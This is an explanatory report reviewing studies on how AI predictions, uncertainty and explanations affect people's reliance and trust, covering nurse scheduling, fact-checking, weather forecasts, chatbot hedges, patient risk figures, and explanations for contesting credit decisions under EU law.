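Explanations may matter most when the model is highly uncertain. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, had people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and in the other it gave numbers and detailed justifications. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, but the numbers and justifications improved their performance especially in those cases. Because Daphne gave both together, the experiment can't show which helped.

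Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) report in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* that more uncertainty information is not always better. They gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts gave people a more accurate idea of when to expect the system to be right and had a favourable effect on mental effort. These two changes accounted for more appropriate reliance on the advice.

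Jaki and colleagues recommend the moderate amount, but the case for it over the large amount is not strong. The large amount's only shortcoming was that it did not make the system seem more transparent, and perceived transparency did not explain how appropriately people relied on the system.

Showing uncertainty without an explanation can be counterproductive. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant ward managers. The tool forecast how many nurses a ward would need over the next 30 days and how many would be absent. Each participant tried three versions of the tool and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7.

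| What the forecast showed | Average confidence |
| --- | --- |
| A line | 5.00 |
| A line with a shaded uncertainty band | 3.94 |
| A line, a band and a record of earlier forecasts | 4.44 |

Only the drop from 5.00 to 3.94 was statistically significant. The band made people less confident, but they answered ordinary questions about the forecast roughly equally well with all three versions.

A wider band means more uncertainty, but many participants misread it, often by looking at how high it reached. Suppose the band runs from 8 to 10 nurses on Monday and from 4 to 9 on Tuesday. Tuesday is more uncertain, but someone who looks for the highest point will choose Monday. People who saw the band scored 0.94 for finding the days that needed action but only 0.31 for finding the days when absences were most uncertain, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones.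 A note explaining how to read the band did not solve the problem.

Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is doubtful. But Rollwagen and colleagues drew the uncertainty bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the experiment could not test whether people's confidence matched the reliability of a real forecast. Planners who can't find the uncertain days lose confidence without learning where to be careful. Some who understood the band still did not know what to do about it. One planner's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

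Nine of the 16 people wanted the forecast to come with explanations, such as why the tool had picked out a particular date. Rollwagen and colleagues tested explanations on the tool's suggestions for changing individual shifts, but not together with the forecast. People accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions when given short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing", compared with 4.44 without reasons.

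Eye tracking, however, showed that the typical share of viewing time people spent on the schedule itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions rose. Rollwagen and colleagues think that people used the explanations as reassurance instead of checking for themselves. Some of the shift was unavoidable because the explanations gave people more to read. It is still a concern because a planner would need to look at the schedule to notice that a suggestion was wrong.

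### Chance or missing knowledge

Ana's score is uncertain partly because of chance and partly because the model's training data included few people like her. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, tested whether people react differently to these two kinds of uncertainty. In their experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with a model's help. They relied on the model less when they saw either kind of uncertainty than when they saw none. Showing them randomness in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) reduced their reliance more than showing them gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

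It would often make more sense to rely less on a model when its uncertainty comes from a gap in knowledge than when it comes from chance. The caseworker can't predict chance events any better than the model can, so ignoring the score because of them would gain her nothing. But if the model was trained on few people in Ana's trade, a caseworker who has placed a dozen of them may make a better estimate. Participants may have taken "randomness" to mean that the data were bad, and a gap in knowledge to be a limited problem. Asrzad and colleagues measured reliance, and lower reliance is harmful only if people's own estimates are worse than the model's.

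An office that reports both kinds of uncertainty should therefore also explain what each means for the caseworker. If the uncertainty comes from a gap in knowledge, the display could read, "Few past jobseekers had this trade. Use what you know about it." If it comes from chance, the office could state that 45 in 100 similar people stayed out of work and that further checking is unlikely to reduce the uncertainty.

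### Explaining why a model is unsure

An explanation can also be about the uncertainty itself. Fact-checkers, for example, often have to reconcile sources that conflict, and a certainty of 60% doesn't show them which sources those are. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a method called CLUE to do this. It works with a language model that judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither:

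1. Measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the three verdicts. The measure is entropy, u = −Σ P log P. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give 0.94. The maximum, for three equal probabilities, is 1.10.
2. Use the model's attention weights, which govern how it combines information from different words, to find pairs of phrases that matter to its verdict. A pair might link a phrase in the claim to one in the evidence, or link two pieces of evidence.
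3. Have a language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Have the original model explain how the three most important pairs affect its certainty.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the text and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. With ordinary prompting, the correlation was negative for all three models they mainly tested, between −0.03 and −0.13. With CLUE, it was positive but at most about 0.10. CLUE's explanations therefore follow the model's uncertainty better than those from ordinary prompting, but only loosely.

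Twelve people then ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each ranking included two versions of CLUE and one ordinary explanation, so a CLUE explanation would have come first about 67% of the time by chance. One came first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion. For overall quality, the result was 67.8%, barely above chance.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations improve decisions. They showed 208 members of the public eight claims, each with a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two pieces of evidence that people could open. One group also saw a CLUE explanation of the certainty, and another saw an explanation of the verdict. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The model was wrong about half the claims.

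| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | Number only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdict were not statistically significant. People who saw the certainty explained used both wrong and right verdicts least often, so they may simply have been more cautious. People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the number alone, but neither detectably improved their decisions.

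Participants said they had used the evidence itself in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source of information. Those without a written explanation were much more likely to read all of the evidence, which may have made up for the missing explanation. Warren and colleagues point out that few people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources, but in this study the documents opened inside the task.

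The wording of the explanations may also have hidden a benefit. For a claim about windmills, readers saw a CLUE explanation that the match between "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building" in the claim lowered the model's certainty. One participant found some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused". A plainer statement, such as "the two sources disagree about how long a turbine takes to repay its energy", might work better. Professional fact-checkers might also make more use of CLUE, but Sun and colleagues have not yet tested it with them.

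### Choosing a display

For a single yes-or-no prediction, an office could start with a calibrated probability, because explanations did not improve accuracy further in most of these experiments. An attribution would be worth adding if caseworkers need to understand how the model works, for example to tell Ana which facts affected her score. For a difficult case with several possible diagnoses, Dutta and colleagues' results support giving numerical likelihoods with detailed reasons.

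When a prediction rests on documents, people should be able to open them alongside it. A shaded uncertainty band helps a shift planner less than a warning with a suggested response, such as "Absences on Tuesday are hard to predict. Consider one spare nurse." Rollwagen and colleagues recommend written warnings or colour-coded risk levels, but they have not tested whether planners use either well.

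An employment office could also show the uncertainty on every file but show the explanation only when the range crosses the cut-off. Ana's caseworker would then read perhaps six attributions instead of forty. She would also see fewer in cases where she and the model were both confident, which is where Papantonis and Belle found that accuracy fell. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, although it follows most directly from the reasoning for combining the two.

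## How should the uncertainty of an AI forecast be told to the public?

An employment office can train its caseworkers to read a display, and a hospital can ask its ward managers what they misread, but a weather service can do little of either with the millions of people who glance at its forecasts. They use the forecasts to make decisions the forecaster never hears about, such as whether to move a school fair indoors. Forecasters, journalists and doctors have often kept uncertainty to themselves, partly because they fear that people won't understand it and partly because they expect to lose trust by admitting it.

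### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether telling people about uncertainty lowers their trust. In the first, some participants read that, according to an official report, 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only this figure, a second also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

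The table pools the four online experiments. It gives standardised differences from the group that saw only the number.

| | Numerical range | "Could be higher or lower" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw the range has about a 54% chance of trusting the number less than someone who saw only the number. The chance is about 65% for someone who saw the vague statement. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

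The fifth experiment ran in a live article on the BBC News website in October 2019. The article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some readers saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". That range includes 3.8%, so readers had reason to doubt that unemployment had risen. Those who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain than other readers did, but they did not trust the figure, the statisticians or the journalist significantly less. These readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of seven on average, so the result may not apply to people who distrust official figures. In the online experiment on migration, however, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less in general but reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did.

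All five experiments concerned the present or the past, and people might judge a forecast differently. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies of COVID-19 figures. In the first, 10,519 people in 12 countries were told that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. The second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, compared current deaths with projected deaths, and adding a range had a minimal effect on trust in the projections too. Telling people only that a number was uncertain could lower trust in both the number and its source.

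However, Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. People can also react in opposite ways even when the average effect is small. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

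If people who had assumed the number was exact now trust it a little less, that is reasonable. A bigger problem for forecasters is that people hardly noticed how wide the range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, it did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to people. They suggest this was because people had nothing to compare the range with. A weather service could supply the comparison by saying, "Saturday's high will be between 17 and 25°C. Our range for the next day is usually about 3 degrees wide."

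Some common hedges don't convey uncertainty. People who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the number was no more uncertain than people who read "116,000" did. In the same experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust in the number, while "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not, although both give the same information. This difference did not recur in the migration experiment, so it is a weak reason to avoid the plus-minus sign. The evidence for putting a figure on uncertainty is much stronger, since a vague statement that the number was uncertain lowered trust in it in all four online experiments.

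### What is the 30% a percentage of?

Forecasters also doubt whether the public understands probabilities. *Probability forecasts* (Mylne, 2026), which brings together 25 years of research, concludes that this doubt is mistaken. Mylne had already set out much of the evidence on communication in *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023), a review for the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. The review draws heavily on a systematic search by Ripberger and colleagues that identified 327 relevant studies. In nearly all the studies they assessed, people decided better, trusted the information more or understood it better when forecasters gave probabilities instead of a single prediction. Mylne's job is to promote probability forecasts, so he is not a neutral judge, but the conclusion does not rest on his own experiments.

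The probabilities come from an *ensemble*, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. An ensemble typically has 20 to 50 runs, according to the Met Office. Suppose that in 15 of 50 runs it rains in Leeds between 2 and 5 p.m. on Saturday, when a school plans to hold its fair. If the ensemble is calibrated, the chance of rain is 30%.

People generally know what 30% means but have more trouble with the *reference class*, the set of cases it is a percentage of. A 30% chance of rain means that it rains on 30% of the occasions when the service issues that forecast for a given place and period. Some people think it means that it will rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Here is the Leeds forecast in several formats.

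| Format | Forecast | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare percentage | 30% chance of rain on Saturday | 30% of the day, or of the city? |
| Percentage of a defined event | 30% chance of rain in Leeds between 2 and 5 p.m., 70% chance that it stays dry | Long for a phone screen |
| Natural frequency | Out of 10 afternoons with a forecast like this, Leeds gets rain on 3 | Longer still |
| Count of simulations | It rains in Leeds in 15 of our 50 simulations | Useful only if the simulations are calibrated |
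| Range | Between 0 and 4 mm of rain | Hides the fact that no rain is the likeliest result |
| Word | Rain is possible | Readers disagree about what "possible" means |
| Word and number | Rain is possible but unlikely (30% chance) | Still needs a time and a place |

The second version is probably the best general choice. Mylne cites an experiment in which people misread the reference class significantly less often when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. Another study found that most people chose the correct meaning when it was described as the percentage of simulations that predict rain. This suggests that people seemed confused in some earlier tests because the correct answer was clumsily worded.

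Words alone fail to convey a probability because people interpret them differently for different events. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1% to 5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10% to 15%. Ripberger and colleagues therefore recommend putting a number next to every such word. Mylne adds that the words still help people who are less comfortable with numbers, and that "30% chance" puts fewer people off than "30% probability".

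The choice between percentages and natural frequencies is less clear. Experts on medical risk have often recommended frequencies, but studies of which format people understand better have had mixed results. Many users of weather forecasts prefer percentages. In one group of UK students, 90% liked the percentage format and 33% liked frequencies, and participants in Met Office interviews called "1 in 10" a long-winded way of saying 10%. Some also thought a figure such as 73% implied too much precision.

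### Do people make better decisions with the number?

In an experiment that Mylne describes, Roulston and Kaplan showed students temperature forecasts and paid them for choosing the outcome that came true. Students who saw only a single temperature picked the most probable outcome 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who also saw the uncertainty. Most of the difference came from questions that students could not answer from a single temperature. In a similar experiment by Marimo and colleagues, people who saw the uncertainty did slightly worse on questions where a single figure was enough, but much better on the others.

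Students may be unusually good with numbers, so the Met Office and its partners also ran an online game in which more than 8,000 people managed an ice-cream stand. Players who were shown a probability of rain scored better on average than those who weren't. Players who saw only a rain symbol greatly overestimated the chance of rain, and a percentage worked better than labels such as "high" or "medium". People who choose to play a weather game may not be typical either, but they made decisions, whereas the trust experiments only collected ratings.

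A number is useful because people with different stakes may need to make different decisions from the same forecast. Suppose that hiring a hall for the fair costs £150 and rain would cost the school £1,000 in lost takings. The hall is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above the cost divided by the loss, 150 / 1,000 = 15%, so the school should book it. A family planning a picnic that they could easily eat at home should keep their plans. Being told only that "rain is unlikely" would have been enough for the family, but it would have misled the school into not booking the hall.

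People don't automatically apply that rule. In another experiment by Roulston, participants decided whether to salt roads, knowing what salting cost and what they would lose if an untreated road froze. They earned more when they saw how uncertain each temperature forecast was. Adding the probability of freezing didn't increase their earnings further, and few came close to the best possible decisions. Although none of these experiments tested it, a forecast could therefore include the arithmetic: "With a 30% chance of rain, cover is worth paying for if getting wet would cost you more than about three times its price."

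### The confidence gap for AI forecasts

A conventional forecast model uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI weather model learns from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. In August 2026 the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reported on a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80% would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, both for daily life and for important events, compared with about 40% for potential AI forecasts. For confidence in the forecasts' accuracy, the figures were about 78% and 45%.

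Lack of knowledge explains part of the gap. A companion article, the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, reports that about a fifth of respondents did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based ones. Among people who gave an opinion, about 45 in 80, or 56%, expected AI forecasts to be accurate, which narrows the gap in perceived accuracy from 33 percentage points to about 23. The remaining gap means that many people had a low opinion of forecasts they had never knowingly used. Confidence is limited even in physics-based forecasts. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that 30% of respondents were "very confident" in them, compared with 11% for AI forecasts.

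The survey doesn't show whether explaining how the AI model works would help, but the figures for physics-based forecasts give a reason for doubt. Nearly everyone had a view on the accuracy of these forecasts. Few of them could have explained the equations behind the forecasts, but they had decades of forecasts to compare with the weather. Edward Pope, who led the research, likewise attributes confidence in existing forecasts to direct experience and expects trust in AI forecasts to take time. The experiments on decisions with and without explanations also suggest caution, since an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

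A track record gives people something closer to experience. A weather service could run an AI model and a physics-based model on the same days and publish the results in a form anyone can check: "Last year the AI model gave Leeds a 30% chance of rain on 60 days, and it rained on 19 of them. The physics-based model gave 30% on 55 days, and it rained on 15." These figures are invented, but a service that tests new models alongside old ones, as the Met Office does, would have real ones.

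A track record includes the fewest cases of the severe events that matter most. If a region had ten severe storms in five years and one model warned of nine while the other warned of eight, their records differ by a single storm. An explanation could be more useful here, for example if it included the number of such storms in the AI model's training data. Wang and Qin (2026), in *From speed to trust*, propose standard labels for AI-based forecasts of extreme weather, together with *model cards*, short documents about a model. A card for the public might state that a model performs well on ordinary rain but learned from few storms of the kind now approaching.

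If an AI model is better at predicting tomorrow's temperature and worse at predicting flash floods, people should rely on it more for temperature than for floods. Closing the gap should therefore not be the aim in itself. A campaign that raised confidence from 40% to 80% for every kind of forecast would leave some people relying too much on the flood forecasts.

### Forecasters as interpreters

Professional forecasters know a lot about when to doubt a model. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 50 of them in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo. The forecasters considered their models good at predicting widespread rain, poor at predicting showers and fog, and too warm on the coldest winter nights. Several of these judgements match known weaknesses of the models. A forecaster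 who sees a prediction of −15°C for a clear January night can therefore tell the public to expect a lower temperature than the model predicts.

Forecasters build this knowledge mainly by comparing forecasts with the weather over many shifts. Remes and colleagues asked forecasters in Bergen and Oslo what they would need to trust an AI model as much as a conventional one. The forecasters wanted systematic comparisons with both observations and existing models, case studies of extreme events, and at least 6 to 12 months of using the two side by side. They also wanted to know what data the model had learned from, whether those data included extremes, and whether its forecasts were physically realistic.

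US forecasters describe a similar process. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters about experimental AI products for severe storms. One refused to believe in a "black box" without understanding it and seeing it in action, but thought that knowing how a model worked mattered less once trust was established. Another would use a model that performed well without needing to know how it worked. Most people who read a forecast on their phones have neither the time nor the training to assess a model in these ways, so they depend on someone else having done so.

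The label "AI" bothered forecasters much less than it seems to bother the public. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) covers those 16 interviews and 13 more about coastal fog. Twelve of the forecasters reviewed a product before the interviewers told them it was AI. Several had already guessed, but none reported a worse opinion of the product after being told. One mildly sceptical forecaster ended up with a better opinion of AI because the product resembled tools already in use. The interviews may understate forecasters' dislike of AI, since some may not have wanted to sound hostile in front of researchers who were developing such tools, and those who disliked AI may have declined to take part. Still, a weather service might win over some sceptics by showing them a familiar kind of forecast with its track record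 and a clear AI label, instead of asking them about AI in the abstract.

The Norwegian forecasters suggested using social media and articles to tell the public about forecast quality and explain plainly why some weather is hard to predict. On the day of the school fair, a post might read: "Showers are forming over the Pennines. We can't yet tell which towns they will hit, but we should know more by 11 a.m." The school would then know why the forecast is uncertain and when to check again.

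AI may eventually write that sentence instead of a person. Meteorologists at the Met Office draft all of its nearly 300 text forecasts and similar products, but the office has been testing whether AI can do some of the drafting, as Bell reports in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data and write the Shipping Forecast*. A drafting system would need to keep the probabilities from the data in the text. If it turned a 30% chance of rain into "rain is possible", it would leave out the number, which was the part of the forecast the school needed most.

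### When a chatbot isn't sure

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of opening a forecast. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but it should stay dry" resembles the vague statements that van der Bles and colleagues tested, because it mentions uncertainty without giving its size. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this kind of phrase with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine hedged in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal hedge, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

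Lower trust was useful in that experiment because people had been trusting the engine too much. In general, whether a hedge helps depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and hedges on 30.

| | Hedged answers that are right | Other answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful hedging | 15 of 30 (50%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
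| Useless hedging | 24 of 30 (80%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |

In the first row, a reader who double-checks only the hedged answers will look at 15 of the 20 errors. In the second, the same effort covers only six errors, and the reader will also distrust 24 correct answers. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell which kind of chatbot wrote it. A developer could test the chatbot on questions with known answers and publish how often its hedged answers are right.

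For a question about the weather, it is simpler for the chatbot to pass on the weather service's own figure: "The Met Office gives a 30% chance of rain in Leeds between 2 and 5 p.m. It issued that forecast at 6 a.m." If the chatbot found no recent forecast, it should say so, for example "I couldn't find a forecast for Saturday," so that the school knows to look elsewhere. If it only said "I'm not sure," the school couldn't tell whether the weather was hard to predict or the chatbot had no forecast.

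### Risk estimates for patients

Patients also face the reference-class problem when they are told their own risk. Suppose a model gives Maria, who is 58, a 12% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. She will either have one or not, and neither outcome will show whether the figure was right. Her doctor could put it this way: "Out of 100 people with your age, blood pressure and cholesterol, about 12 will have a heart attack in the next ten years and 88 will not." This makes clear that the number describes a group, and it lets Maria ask whether the group resembles her. The group may not resemble her if her father and brother both had heart attacks young and the model does not use family history.

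The doctor could also show her an *icon array*, a grid of 100 small figures with 12 coloured in. Mylne notes that icon arrays are common in medicine but rare in weather forecasting, and that many studies found they improve people's understanding of risk. They seem to work because people can count the exact number and see the rough proportion at a glance, which helps those who find numbers difficult.

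It is harder to show Maria that the 12% is uncertain, for example that the model's range runs from 8% to 16%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. A confidence interval on the graph confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. Women in the more-educated groups accepted the interval more readily and generally wanted patients to see it.

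The graph may have been part of the difficulty, because it showed a *relative* reduction, and a percentage of a percentage is hard to picture even without an interval around it. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25%, with an interval from 5% to 40%. Maria's doctor could convert these percentages into numbers of people at her level of risk and tell her, "If 100 people like you take this drug for ten years, about 3 will avoid a heart attack because of it. It could be as few as 1 or as many as 5. About 9 will have one anyway, and 88 would not have had one even without the drug." The focus groups did not try this wording, but it includes the uncertainty and lets Maria weigh the benefit against ten years of side effects.

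## Can an explanation help people challenge a decision about them?

Maria can discuss her 12% risk with her doctor and choose what to do about it, but Ana has no such choice if the employment office offers coaching only to jobseekers who score above 0.50 and turns her down at 0.45. To get that decision changed, she has to find something wrong with it. The office may have the wrong end date for her last job, or its model may give too much weight to one fact or ignore something important, such as the disappearance of her trade from the town. An explanation could help her notice any of these errors, but an explanation that exposes one can make another harder to see.

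### Spotting a bad credit decision

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, tested this with a randomised experiment. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, had 8,860 UK adults judge five decisions on credit card applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant, read the applicant's profile and the lender's message, and either accepted the decision or challenged it. They knew the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for each right answer.

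The algorithm was a simple decision tree that the researchers had built from real credit files to predict who would miss a payment in the next 12 months. One acceptance and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals:

- In one, the lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- In another, the algorithm refused someone because of debt collection alone, although the applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their credit limit.
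- In the last, the algorithm took no account of relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation throughout. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them, with their sources and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the inputs the algorithm had used, with how important each was and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third added sources and averages to the second. The fourth also gave the exact rule. In one message reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the last 24 months, which means one or more.

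The first column of figures shows how many people judged each decision correctly when they saw the available data. The other columns show the difference in percentage points.

| Decision | Available data | Inputs used | Inputs, sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
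| Refusal based on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The three explanations of how the algorithm worked helped a little when the data were wrong but did harm when the reasoning was wrong. Only about 31% of the people who saw the rule challenged the refusal of the applicant who earned £280,000. Yet people who saw any of the three explanations were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and more of them thought they had enough information. They were also better at naming the most important input (83% to 85%, compared with 67%). A lender that tested only whether customers understood and liked its explanations would therefore probably have chosen one of the worse ones.

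The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of cases. Someone who challenged every refusal without reading anything would have got four of the five decisions right, or 80%, close to the best group's 82%. A real lender presumably gets a smaller share of its decisions wrong, so the results for each kind of error are more useful than the average.

### Why more explanation led to worse judgements

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that simple errors stand out more when there is less to read. For the correct refusal, for instance, the list of available data had six entries, while the list of inputs used had one. A shorter list could explain why people caught slightly more data errors, but not why the same people missed more errors of reasoning.

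The second hypothesis is that people who see how an algorithm reached a decision check whether it followed its own logic, not whether the logic is any good. The best evidence for this comes from comparing the third and fourth explanations, which differed only in whether they included the rule. When the rule was added, the share of people who challenged the refusal based on one fact fell from 71% to 59%, and the share who challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts fell from 36% to 31%.

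Part of the loss may also have a simpler cause, which is that only the first explanation listed the facts that the algorithm had ignored. It put each applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, £43,166, so an income of £280,000 was hard to overlook. The other explanations left out any input that the algorithm hadn't used, so participants had to notice the income in the applicant's profile. The experiment can't separate the harm done by explaining the algorithm's workings from the harm done by omitting those facts. Separating them would have required a fifth version that listed all the data and marked what the algorithm had used.

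The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The disadvantage of explaining the algorithm was measured only against listing the data. Belton and colleagues thought it would not be very informative to ask people to judge a decision without telling them anything about how the lender had made it, but anyone who is refused without an explanation is in that position.

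Finally, these participants had not been refused anything. A real applicant who needs the money may look harder for mistakes, or may challenge a correct refusal out of frustration. The researchers also used their own model of who would miss a payment to decide which refusals were wrong, but a lender may have other reasons to turn someone down.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets rules for decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts such decisions and, where it permits them, generally requires safeguards, including the person's right to have a human step in, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

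In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what explanations people can demand, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone provider had refused a customer a contract because of a negative score from the company (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Explainability*). She later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but could not get a clear account of the first one. The company argued that its methods were a trade secret.

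The Court ruled that the company had to give the customer all the relevant information about the procedure and principles it applied to her data to reach that result, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. A company can't use trade secrecy as an absolute defence. Bauer and colleagues think the Court had in mind something like a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her what she could change to get a different score.

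According to Bauer and colleagues, a regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each piece of data had carried in a person's score, and what the score would have been without it. Shapley values don't show what the score would have been without a particular fact, so an organisation that receives such an order can't comply by sending only a chart of Shapley values.

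Ana may have none of these GDPR rights if her caseworker makes a real decision rather than just approving the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help her, because it covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a person has the final word. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on Ana, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

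Article 86 does not include a right to have the decision reconsidered. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must still enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

### Did the 2026 amendments postpone Article 86?

Article 86 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, but it will have no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article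 86* shows.

However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems in Annex III, and Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part. Until Article 6 applies, no system legally counts as high-risk. When the amendments were still a proposal, the European Commission told national governments in a presentation, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), that Article 86 might already apply but would not yet have practical effect. The presentation is not binding, but the final regulation creates the same situation.

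Some people may have to wait even longer. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start, the Act generally applies to it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public employment office that keeps an old model unchanged might not have to give Ana an explanation under Article 86 until then. A private lender that does the same would have no fixed deadline. The GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

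### What a counterfactual can tell a refused applicant

The Court of Justice seems to favour counterfactual explanations, so it matters what an applicant can do with one. Bauer and colleagues imagine an applicant, Bob, whose score of 640 is too low for a loan. A counterfactual search shows that he would have scored above 700 if his income had been 60,000 instead of 40,000, or if he had been using 30% of his available credit instead of 85%.

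If the search is accurate, Bob knows that either change to his record would have produced a different output, but he doesn't know how to make either change. He could lower the share of credit he uses by taking out another card, but that would add a new account to his record, which might reduce his score. He also doesn't know whether the lender will still use the same model by the time he has made the change.

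Ana's case is stranger, because a higher predicted risk would get her what she wants. The software might give the explanation, "You would have been offered coaching if you had been out of work for eight months instead of six." This could accurately describe the model, but following it as advice would mean staying unemployed for another two months. It also doesn't help her argue that the office shouldn't make people wait so long.

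Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability. *Recourse* means steps a person can take to get a different decision in future. They define *contestability* as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that someone revoke a decision already made. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove the decision wrong.

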